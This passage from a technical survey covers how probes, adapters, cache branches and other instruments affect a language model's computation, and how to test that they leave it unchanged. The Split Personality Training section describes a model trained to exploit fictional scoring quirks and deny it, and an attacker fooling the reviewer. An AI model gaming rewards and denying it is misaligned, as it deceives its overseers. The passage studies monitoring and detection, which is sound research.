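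Zhang and colleagues call this separation "path isolation". They use the same layer-by-layer argument to prove that the original tokens keep the activations and predictions they would have had without the appended tokens. The original tokens must also keep their position numbers, so each appended token reuses the number of the blank it stands for. In measurements on one model, the appended tokens lengthened the sequence by 1.2% to 3.6% and made each step 4.2% to 9.0% slower.

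The proof covers a single pass. After that pass, LEAP fills in the blanks where the two predictions agree and the model is confident enough, so the next pass starts from a different text. LEAP needed about 30% fewer steps than the standard method, and accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.5 percentage points across five benchmarks and two models. LEAP is meant to speed up the model, but someone who only wanted to measure the model would have to discard the second set of predictions.

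An attention mask keeps added tokens from changing the host model's activations, but retraining the model's weights can still change them. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns GPT-2 into a diffusion model with a mask that stops the prompt's tokens from attending to the text the model is filling in. Changes to that text therefore never alter the prompt's activations. But the method also retrains GPT-2's weights, so those activations differ from the ones the original GPT-2 would compute.

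### Asking on a branch of the cache

In a causal model, the usual mask already hides the instrument token from the others if it comes last:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column is the same as before. A question that comes after the model's answer therefore can't change the activations that produced the answer, but it can change everything the model writes afterwards. To prevent that too, a researcher can ask it on a branch of the KV cache:

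1. The host processes the prompt and writes its answer, and the program keeps the keys and values.
2. The program starts a branch from those keys and values and adds the question there.
3. The model writes its report on the branch. The new keys and values go only into the branch's own cache.
4. The program deletes the branch, and the host continues from the original cache with the user's next message.

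Asking the question in a branch keeps it from affecting the host, but the report still comes from a state that the question has altered, as Martorell and Bianchi found with their rating questions.

The software also has to keep the branches independent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this on Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times and therefore stores 192 sets of keys and values per token. Each branch has its own cache, position numbers and attention mask. The branches stayed independent when the program split, batched, removed or perturbed them. Using the cache gave the same results as recomputing everything, bit for bit on the prompt and within rounding error on the text that followed.

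A design can also give the branch control over the host. *SideQuest* (2026) does this to manage memory in long tasks. On the branch, the model reads the conversation and lists old search results and other tool outputs that it no longer needs. When the main conversation finishes its current turn, the program deletes those outputs from the cache. The branch adds nothing to the host's context, but deleting part of that context changes the host's later activations.

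### Adapters that switch on after the answer

A model may be bad at answering questions about itself, or its developers may have trained it to conceal something. A researcher can train a LoRA adapter to answer such questions, but an ordinary adapter changes the weights for every token. The adapted model therefore has to reprocess the whole transcript before it can answer, and the keys and values it computes differ from the original model's.

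Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by leaving the adapter off for the transcript. If $x_t$ is the input to a weight matrix $W$ at token $t$, the output is

$$y_t = \left(W + m_t\, \frac{\alpha}{R}\, BA\right) x_t$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the adapter's matrices, their rank $R$ sets how thin they are, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. The binary mask $m_t$ is 0 for the prompt and the answer, and 1 from a marker just before the question until the end of the report. Where $m_t = 0$, the formula reduces to the host's own $W x_t$.

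The design depends on causal order as well as the binary mask. The mask applies the host's original weights to the transcript's tokens, and causal order stops those tokens from attending to the question or the report. Greenewald and colleagues prove from these two facts that all internal states before the marker are the same with and without the adapter. In a model with bidirectional attention, the transcript's tokens could attend to the report, so the binary mask alone would not guarantee this.

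Their aim was speed, since an adapter that accepts the host's cache can start writing almost immediately. On the longest prompts, it finished more than 20 times as fast as an ordinary adapter for most of the seven models they timed. Reusing the cache did not consistently reduce accuracy. Over seven tasks and four models, the median difference was zero and the mean was 0.6 percentage points in favour of ordinary adapters. But individual results varied widely. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter that reused the cache scored 35% on one task, where the ordinary adapter scored 86%, and 89% on another, where the ordinary adapter scored 52%. With so much variation, the averages can't rule out a moderate loss.

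One late adapter rates how certain the host model should be of its answer, on a scale from 0 to 9. Its ratings differed from the targets by 0.49 steps on average, compared with 0.50 for an ordinary adapter. The targets came from a separate method for estimating confidence, so the late adapter learned to match that method about as well as the ordinary adapter did. This comparison doesn't show whether the ratings were right.

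A side network runs outside the host model's layers. *AERIC* (2026) attaches one to a frozen language model to warn of harmful dialogue before it appears. At each new token, the side network takes an activation the host has already computed and a stored summary of the prompt's activations, reduces them to 128 numbers, and calculates three scores. The scores never enter the host, and the side network needs no extra pass through the host. But it uses only the activations its designers selected, whereas a late adapter can attend to the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer.

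### Split Personality Training

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used adapters to make a model review its own behaviour. After the model has answered with the adapter off, the program replaces the token that ends its turn with a special marker, switches the adapter on, and adds an instruction to review the answer for some kind of misconduct. The model writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail, and the program removes the review before the conversation continues.

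Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks for the training data, each with two versions of the instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause bad behaviour. For example, the host might have to assess an essay either with no further guidance or with an instruction to avoid upsetting the student. The host answered, and Claude wrote the review that the adapter should learn to produce. Claude knew which instructions the host had received, so its reviews could contain information that the answer alone did not reveal. The full collection had 28,321 examples from six models.

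The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were supposedly scored. For example, it adds a country's population in brackets even when this is irrelevant. Further training had taught it to deny exploiting the quirks. Because the quirks are fictional, an outside reader can't easily recognise this behaviour as misconduct.

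Dietz and colleagues compared two ways of using the adapter. Neither can change the original answer, which the host has already written without the adapter. In the reprocessing version, the adapter is active on the whole transcript, so the model computes new activations for the conversation and writes the review from those. In the masked version, the adapter stays off until the marker, so the review draws on the original cache.

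| Reviewer | Source of training answers | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model, no adapter | None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | None | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Reprocessing version | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Reprocessing version | Audited model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked version | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
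| Masked version | Audited model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The version that reads the original trace did worse by 11.2 and 8.7 percentage points. This may be because an adapter that is active on the transcript can learn to make signs of misconduct stand out in the keys, so that the reviewer's queries find them more easily. The masked adapter can only use the keys the host computed. Greenewald and colleagues similarly suspect that late adapters sometimes need a higher rank because they can't prepare earlier tokens in this way.

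The size of the gap is uncertain because Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported its result with the best of two to four instructions. With adapters trained on the audited model's answers, accuracy varied by up to 9 points between instructions, about as much as the gap.

An accuracy of 96.0% is impressive for a model that otherwise denied everything, but it doesn't show that the adapter found the evidence in the activations behind the answer, because the model's weights also contain knowledge of the quirks. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it often listed several of its quirks, even though there was no earlier answer to examine. The comparison with ordinary Llama can't show how much this knowledge contributed, because ordinary Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer.

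In another experiment, they tried to separate knowledge of the model's own reasoning from clues in the text. They paired answers with the wrong system prompts, which lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma adapter trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's answers, which Gemma could read but had not produced. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of Gemma's own reasoning. This is a rough estimate, since the two adapters were also trained and tested on different data.

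The reviewer can also be wrong because of what it reads. An automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to get a harmful answer from the host and a pass from the reviewer. Adding a short sentence to the review instruction stopped these attacks on a Qwen model for at least 50 attempts, but none of the sentences tested helped on a Gemma model.

### What the original trace is worth

The two versions of Split Personality Training differ both in what the adapter can change and in which activations it reads, so comparing them doesn't show how useful the original trace is. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026) by using the same kind of late adapter throughout and changing only the context it read.

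Oldfield and colleagues gave four models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, anecdotes from online forums and asked for a single-letter answer on whether the anecdote's author was in the wrong. Each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong. They kept the cases in which the model's answer agreed with the hint, and trained an adapter to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. To determine the correct predictions, they also ran each prompt without the hint.

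One adapter read the original trace. Three others had to make the same predictions from altered versions of the conversation:

- **Paraphrased:** another model had reworded the anecdote.
- **Reformatted:** the words were the same, but the whole conversation appeared inside a single user message.
- **System-prompted:** the conversation was the same, but it followed a note explaining that it was a replay.

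They measured the predictions by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

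| Model | Paraphrased | Reformatted | System-prompted | Original trace | Gain over strongest control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) |

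The original trace helped by at most 0.014, or about 1.4 more correctly ordered pairs per hundred. The gain over paraphrased conversations was larger, but those adapters also lost the exact wording, which can affect how the model answers. The reformatted and system-prompted conversations keep the wording, so they are better controls for the value of the trace.

The small gain is more likely due to the model recomputing most of the relevant information whenever it processes the same text than to the adapters being unable to read activations. In a preliminary test, Oldfield and colleagues either added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations or subtracted it, and the adapters learned to distinguish the two cases, although the text was no help in doing so.

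The original trace was more useful when the model's behaviour depended on the wording. In 13% to 17% of test cases, the hint changed the model's answer for one wording of the anecdote but not for the other. Every method did worse on these cases, but the adapters that read the original trace had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test. A much simpler method that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer in the original run did well overall, but its AUROC fell by up to 0.275 on these cases.

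Oldfield and colleagues found similar results when they tested two of the models as software reviewers that might follow an instruction hidden in the material they were reviewing. The original trace gained 0.011 AUROC over the strongest control for Qwen3-14B and 0.009 for Gemma-4-12B. For Gemma, the simple measure of preference did slightly better than the adapter, though the difference could be due to chance. All these tasks involved one-letter answers without written reasoning, so the trace might matter more or less in long tasks.

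Whether an instrument reads the model's stored keys and values or recomputes them from the transcript probably matters more when the transcript no longer contains everything the model read. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains a model to summarise each block of its reasoning and then hides the block from later tokens. The model computes the summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the full block. *MEMENTO* tests whether they hold more than the summary's words by recomputing them for the same words without the block. It concludes that the original keys and values carry additional information from the block, which an instrument that reprocessed only the visible text would miss.

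### What the guarantees leave out

Each guarantee ends if the report stays in the conversation, because the host attends to it on the next turn like any other text. The program also has to discard the keys and values computed with the adapter on, because the host would have computed different ones for the same words. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) builds this separation into vLLM, a program that runs language models and shares cached blocks of keys and values between requests. Each block computed after an adapter is activated gets a label identifying that adapter, so the host can't reuse it by mistake. The host and the adapters can share blocks computed before activation.

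The layer-by-layer proofs also assume that tokens affect each other only through attention. Standard normalisation meets this condition because it rescales each token separately, but a layer that normalised by an average over all tokens would let the instrument's tokens change the host's. Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can also let this happen. Each token goes to a few of many small networks, and some designs limit how many tokens each network accepts, so an instrument token could take a place in a network that would have gone to a host token, even with a perfect attention mask. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, found a related fault in software for two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, where later tokens could change earlier activations through a part of the network other than attention. Reprocessing a transcript with a new question could therefore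 change the transcript's activations.

Finally, the guarantees don't cover what people do with the reports. Dietz and colleagues argue that developers can make the reviewer as cautious as they like without making the host less capable, which is true as long as nobody acts on the reviews. One of their masked adapters failed 22% of clean answers, so a company that blocked every failed answer would withhold those clean answers from users. As with a probe, training the host to pass the reviews would change the host, even with the adapter off.

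## How reading a model changes its arithmetic

The guarantees for read-only hooks and one-way masks hold in exact arithmetic, but computers round. An instrument that leaves every formula unchanged can still change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the rounded result. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes a token, and the text after it can then change too.

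### Rounding and near ties

Computers store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

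On the left, 0.1 is so small next to $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it. On the right, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication in a language model is a sum of thousands of products, which can be added in many different orders.

Most of these differences don't change the generated text. At temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token, a small change matters only if the top two scores are nearly tied. Near ties are fairly easy to produce in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose two tokens score 20.25 and 20.125, which gives them probabilities of about 53% and 47% if the other tokens have almost none. If a different order of addition raises the lower score by two steps, the sampler picks the other token. The model then continues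 from that token, so the rest of the text can differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab showed how often this happens by sending a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

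### Batch invariance

This variation rarely comes from the timing of parallel threads, although people often blame it on parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once, but the operations that a language model uses to generate text almost always add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched bit for bit.

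The variation came mainly from the other requests on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The arithmetic routines, or kernels, often divide up their sums according to the batch size. In a large batch, one processor core might add up everything for one request. In a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel might split a single request's sum between several cores and add the partial sums at the end. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from attention code, where the batch size determines how many pieces the cached tokens are split into. *Detent* (2026) adds that the batch can affect which kernel the software chooses and how several GPUs combine their results.

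A computation is batch-invariant if a request's results are the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software took.

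Developers of serving software took up the idea quickly. Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that serves language models. The mode had an average slowdown of 34%. In one test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also works when the sampler picks tokens at random, because users can fix the random seed for each request.

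vLLM, another serving program, has a similar mode. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested its first version and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant, though they did not try the model its developers had used. The current documentation, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, lists dozens of models that passed its tests, including several mixture-of-experts models. It still describes the feature as beta, and users have to switch it on.

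Making one user's output reproducible can also slow down other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed reproducible output forced all 11 requests in the batch onto slower kernels, which cut total throughput by 56%. More recent systems have reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving with "minimal performance overhead", and *Detent* reports nearly the speed of ordinary serving.

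### How instruments change the arithmetic

Asking for attention weights can make interpretability software switch to a different attention routine, as Dumas noted. Fast routines process the keys in blocks and keep only running totals, so they never store the full table of weights. To return that table, the software has to use a routine that computes all the weights before averaging the values. The formula is the same, but the additions happen in a different order, which affects the host model's output even though the researcher only asked to see the weights.

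Hooks can have a similar effect on compiled code. A compiler speeds up a model by fusing several operations into one kernel, which may never write the intermediate results to memory. If a hook copies one of those results, the software has to store it, and may have to run the operations separately and round in between. If the researcher attaches the hook after compilation, the compiled code may skip it, and the hook will record nothing.

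Bugs in vLLM confirm that compilation can change the exact numerical results. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a test in which two ways of generating text should have produced the same output but sometimes did not. The investigation led to a report that compilation, or a related way of replaying GPU operations, can break batch invariance on older GPUs. On several newer types of GPU, vLLM turns off the compiler for some models when users request batch invariance. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) also lists the cache of compiled code, the order of requests, the device and the state of the server as sources of variation at temperature zero.

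Some interpretability libraries rewrite a model's weights before anyone attaches a hook. TransformerLens, a widely used library, can fold the scale weights of a normalisation step into the matrix that follows it. If $n$ is the normalised vector, $g$ the list of scale weights and $W$ the next matrix, then

$$W(g \odot n) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,n$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The library computes the matrix in brackets once, when it loads the model. The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but they round at different points. Folding also changes what a researcher sees when studying the weights themselves. A comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, a post about strange tokens in GPT models, points out that the matrix that scores output tokens no longer mirrors the one that converts input tokens into vectors.

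TransformerLens can also subtract the average entry from every vector that a layer adds to the residual stream. For example, it turns $(5, 3, 1)$ into $(2, 0, -2)$. Models with standard layer normalisation already subtract this average before they use the vector, so their predictions stay the same in exact arithmetic. But the activations change by much more than a rounding error. A probe trained on the original activations could give wrong readings on the rewritten model, and someone checking only the outputs would not see why. Loading the model without this step avoids the problem.

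Saving activations leaves less memory for running the model. One layer of Llama-3 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. For all 32 layers, 512 texts of 1,000 tokens would need about 134 gigabytes, more than many data-centre GPUs have. The researcher or the software may then use smaller batches, which can change the rounding unless the kernels are batch-invariant. If the batch size stays the same, the extra memory use doesn't affect the arithmetic.

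In mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits, an instrument's tokens can displace the host's even without rounding. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the competing tokens can come from other sequences in the batch. Putting the instrument's question in a separate request therefore may not prevent displacement. Models without such limits avoid this competition, but when two experts have nearly tied scores, a tiny rounding difference can still send a token to another expert, which may compute something quite different.

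| Change made for the instrument | Effect on the host's results | Effect on speed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Returning attention weights | Different rounding if the attention routine changes | Slower, and uses more memory |
| Hooking into compiled code | Different rounding if operations no longer run together | Often slower |
| Folding scale weights into a matrix | Different rounding | Little |
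| Subtracting the average from the residual stream | Different activations, but the same predictions except for rounding | Little |
| Saving activations | None unless batches or kernels change | Uses memory and takes time to copy |
| Adding tokens to a mixture-of-experts model with capacity limits | Can change which expert processes a host token, even in exact arithmetic | Takes some extra computation |

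### vLLM-Lens

Researchers increasingly attach instruments to serving software because simpler tools are too slow for the largest models. Collecting activations from such a model requires a speed of tens of thousands of tokens per second, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, and the company modified SGLang to reach that speed. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source add-on released in 2026, does similar work in vLLM and supports models with up to a trillion parameters.

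The add-on attaches to vLLM at three points. When a request arrives, it checks whether the user wants activations or steering, and installs PyTorch hooks if necessary. While the model runs, the hooks copy or edit the residual stream. Before vLLM returns the response, the add-on collects the saved activations and attaches them to it.

Because vLLM processes several requests together, the hook has to find which tokens belong to which request. Suppose a batch contains four tokens from request A, one from B and three from C. vLLM keeps a list of where each request begins and ends, here 0, 4, 5 and 8, and a list of the requests' names. If only C's user asked for activations, the hook copies the last three rows of the layer's output, moves them to the computer's main memory and compresses them without losing information. Steering selects rows in the same way, so a researcher can steer C while reading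 B and leaving A alone.

The bookkeeping prevents a hook from directly editing the wrong request, but the requests still share a batch, so they aren't numerically independent. A hook that slows the model down can also affect which requests are waiting when vLLM forms the next batch. With ordinary kernels, either effect could change the last bits of the values computed for a request that nobody is inspecting.

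To measure the overhead, the developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older open model, and saved the activations of every token at one layer. This was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The benchmarks measured only speed, so they don't show whether the outputs matched those of plain vLLM exactly.

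Attaching to the serving software improves accuracy because the activations come from the same program that generates the text. According to *vLLM-Lens*, researchers commonly generated text in vLLM and then ran it through Hugging Face's library to collect activations. That library uses different kernels, so its activations only approximate those from the original run. Two programs can be made to agree, but it takes deliberate effort. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, a training program, got the two to match bit for bit on a small Qwen3 model.

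### When the differences matter

Rounding differences usually have little effect on an average over many prompts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether changing the batch affects how models respond to safety and capability questions. After human review of the apparent changes, the estimated rate of genuine changes was 0.16%. In 55 cases chosen because their scores had changed, standard vLLM changed the verdict in 22 and batch-invariant vLLM in none. A rate of 0.16% is small enough to ignore when measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, unless the difference of interest is of similar size.

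Reproducing a single long run is much harder, because every token is another chance for the texts to diverge. If each token has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of changing, the chance of at least one change in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

If each token independently has an assumed chance $\epsilon$ of one in 10,000 of changing, the chance that at least one changes is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and over 99% for 50,000. Real tokens aren't independent, and for most of them the top two candidates aren't close to tied, but longer runs still give small differences more opportunities to change a token.

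The consequences are worse in agents. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that a changed token can alter a tool call, which changes what the tool returns and then the rest of the run. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B on 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks at temperature zero, sending requests one at a time so that batching could not cause variation. The only planned difference was whether the server reused the keys and values of earlier text or recomputed them. This changed 37.4% of runs with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

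Most of the increase apparently came from the kernels used for 4-bit arithmetic rather than from the low-precision weights. When the 4-bit weights ran through the 16-bit kernels, the rate was not detectably different from the 16-bit model's. On a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers became right and others became wrong, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

A model generates its answer one token at a time, but an instrument that rereads the finished transcript processes many tokens in one pass. The activations can therefore differ slightly from those computed during generation, even with the same weights and text.

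The server's memory of earlier requests can also change a model's output. llama.cpp, one of the two serving programs in the study, stores the states of past conversations by default and reuses them when a new prompt is similar. With this feature on, merely rerunning the tasks with cached text changed 20% to 29% of runs, depending on task order. Without any reuse of earlier text, repeated runs matched in every token and reported probability. An auditor who sends the same server a question between two of an agent's steps might therefore change what the agent does next, even if the question never enters the agent's context.

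Averaging removes only differences that go in both directions. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a comparison in which changing the serving software alone shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points, far more than one would expect from random near ties. If a researcher runs a model with an instrument in one program and without it in another, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the instrument and the software. In *Randomness in large language models*, Vilhuber (2026) recommends treating a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. This is sensible for most studies, but the draws with and without the instrument have to come from the same software.

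To explain a particular agent run, it is safer to save the activations during the run than to try to recreate them later. The saved activations are the ones that led to the agent's actions, whatever order the computer added numbers in. The instrument may still have changed the rounding, so the agent might have acted differently without it, but the researcher will be explaining the run that took place.

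## Testing whether an instrument leaves the model unchanged

A proof that an instrument can't affect its host doesn't rule out bugs or rounding differences in the program, so a researcher has to test the program as well. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Trace the computation from the instrument's outputs and look for any path that leads into the host.
2. Run the host on the same input with and without the instrument, and compare the activations at every layer.
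3. Leave the instrument attached and change its content, such as the wording of a question or the weights of a probe. The host's activations should stay the same.
4. Repeat an identical run several times to find out how much the host varies when nothing has changed.
5. Insert a known disturbance and confirm that the comparison detects it. This is the positive control.

Tracing can easily miss paths outside the residual stream and attention, such as a shared cache, a normalisation step that averages over several tokens, expert capacity limits, the sampler's random number generator, and code that modifies a vector in place.

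Comparing runs with and without the instrument can expose effects that no formula predicts. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, using hooks that only copy activations, placed at different points in a layer of Qwen3-0.6B. Hooks on the residual stream, the values or the feed-forward part left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed the output when the model ran in bfloat16, but not in 32-bit arithmetic. Yu and colleagues attribute the change to the extra rounding to bfloat16 when a hook interrupts fused operations. A test therefore covers only the hook position and numerical precision it was run with.

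If the instrument adds tokens, attaching it also lengthens the sequence, which can change the rounding even if no information reaches the host. Comparing two runs in which the instrument contains different questions of the same length avoids this problem. A correct program should do exactly the same arithmetic on the host's tokens in both runs, so even a tiny difference is suspicious. But this comparison would miss a hook that added the same vector to the host whatever the instrument contained, so it is also necessary to compare runs with and without the instrument.

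### Prefix invariance

Kim and colleagues used the method of changing later content in their August 2026 audit of causal language models. They wanted to know whether later tokens really have no effect on earlier activations, a property they call prefix invariance. If two sequences $x$ and $x'$ have the same tokens up to and including position $t$, then at every layer $\ell$

$$h_{\ell,t}(x) = h_{\ell,t}(x')$$

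To test this, they generate a random sequence of $T$ tokens and make a copy with a different last token. They run the model on each sequence with the KV cache switched off, using hooks to record every layer's output. Then they find the largest difference in any entry at any position before the last:

$$\Delta_\ell = \max_{t<T} \left| h_{\ell,t}(x) - h_{\ell,t}(x') \right|$$

The first layer where $\Delta_\ell$ exceeds a small threshold, usually $10^{-6}$, is where information from the last token first reached an earlier token. The test needs no training or gradients, and it took at most half a second on an ordinary processor for a model with 135 million parameters.

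As a positive control, Kim and colleagues inserted eight kinds of fault into eight public models. One fault shifted a layer's output by one position, so each token received the next token's vector. Another added the average over the whole sequence to every token. They placed each fault in an early, a middle and a late layer of each model, for a total of 192 trials. The test identified the faulty layer in every trial. Without the faults, $\Delta_\ell$ was exactly zero at every layer of every model.

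Inspecting the attention masks revealed none of the 192 faults. This was almost inevitable, because the faults altered the layers' outputs but left the masks correct. The result therefore doesn't show how often inspection would find real bugs, but it does show that a correct mask is not enough to rule out a fault. Two of the eight models have no attention masks because they carry information between tokens in other ways.

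Kim and colleagues also compared several methods on 96 of these faults, in four models.

| Method | Faults detected | Faults traced to the right layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations at every layer | 96 | 96 |
| Compare only the output scores | 96 | 0 |
| Inspect attention masks | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle later tokens and compare the loss on earlier ones | 71 | 0 |
| Check gradients for dependence on later tokens | 96 | 96 |

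Comparing output scores is therefore enough to detect faults this strong, and recording every layer mainly helps to locate them. Gradients locate them equally well but take more memory and don't work with every kind of model code.

They also tried comparing a run that used the KV cache with one that processed the whole sequence at once. This detected all 24 faults in the one model they tested, but it also falsely flagged the correct version, with a difference of 0.000185. The two runs used different code paths, so a small difference did not prove there was a leak. Comparing runs with and without an instrument can have the same problem.

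### Leaks at positions 256 and 128

The first round of the audit used sequences of 48 tokens, which was too short for some models. Zamba2 and Nemotron-H combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. To save time, the program splits the text into chunks, processes each one, then combines their summaries so that each chunk starts from what came before it. If the whole text fits into one chunk, there are no summaries to combine, so a bug in the combining code has no effect.

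Kim and colleagues read the code for six such models in Hugging Face's library before running the longer tests. The code for four of them matched the reference version. The code for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H combined the chunks differently, so the researchers predicted that both models would leak.

In both models, changing a token affected earlier positions. Zamba2-1.2B uses chunks of 256 tokens. In a 512-token sequence, changing the token at position 400 changed the output at earlier positions, starting at exactly position 256, by up to 0.011. Nemotron-H-8B uses chunks of 128 tokens. Changing the last token had no effect on earlier positions in sequences of up to 128 tokens, but at 192 tokens it changed an earlier activation by 0.74.

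The bug was a sum over the wrong index. Let $D_{ij}$ be the weight of chunk $j$'s summary in the state passed to chunk $i$, with $D_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The code should have summed over $j$, the chunks that supply information, but it summed over $i$, the chunks that receive it, so the zeros did not block information from later chunks. The leaks began at the first chunk boundary because the first chunk always starts from a state of zeros. When Kim and colleagues replaced the faulty lines with the reference version, the differences fell to exactly zero in both models.

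The same faulty lines appear in both models, so this is one copied bug, which can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are. The bug is in the library's standard PyTorch code, which runs when the user has not installed the optional faster routines. Kim and colleagues could not test those routines.

A test sequence must therefore extend well beyond the model's chunk length. One extra token is not enough. Zamba2 still appeared to pass at 257 tokens because the only token outside the first chunk was the one that had been changed. The same applies to other built-in lengths, such as the window of a layer that attends only to recent tokens. A test whose transcript and question together fit into one chunk would be weak evidence of how the program handles a long conversation.

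### Three models that ignored their input

Three versions of another model, Falcon-H1, also had differences of exactly zero at every layer. But when Kim and colleagues inserted their usual 24 faults into each version, the test detected none of them.

Kim and colleagues then compared the outputs at the last position, which should have differed because the two sequences had different tokens there, but these were also identical. The models had loaded in a broken state and produced the same output for different inputs, so they would have passed the test no matter how badly they leaked. The researchers could not identify the cause and drew no conclusion about the models themselves.

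Since then, they have treated a clean result as established only if the positive control works on the same loaded copy of the model. They could not apply this rule in a later test of Falcon-H1-1.5B. The model responded to its input and showed no leak, but their method of inserting faults didn't work on its code, so they call that result provisional.

### How small a disturbance the test can detect

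A test can pass a positive control with a large disturbance and still miss a small one, so Kim and colleagues varied the strength of one inserted fault over 15 orders of magnitude in SmolLM2-135M. In 32-bit arithmetic with the usual threshold, the test traced faults as weak as $10^{-6}$ of full strength to the right layer. Lowering the threshold to $10^{-14}$ extended this to $10^{-10}$, with no false alarms because the correct model's differences were exactly zero. At $10^{-11}$ and below, rounding removed the disturbance before it could change the layer's output, so no threshold could have detected the fault.

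Varying the size of a disturbance also helps distinguish leaks from rounding noise, because if information leaks, a larger change to a later token should have a larger effect on earlier positions. Two other models, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny and Jamba-tiny, had small but repeatable differences of about $10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to a later token's input vector and measured the effect on earlier positions.

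| Strength of the change | Zamba2-1.2B (leaks) | Granite-4.0-H-Tiny (rounding noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 0.000013 |
| 0.01 | 0.00012 | 0.000015 |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.000011 |

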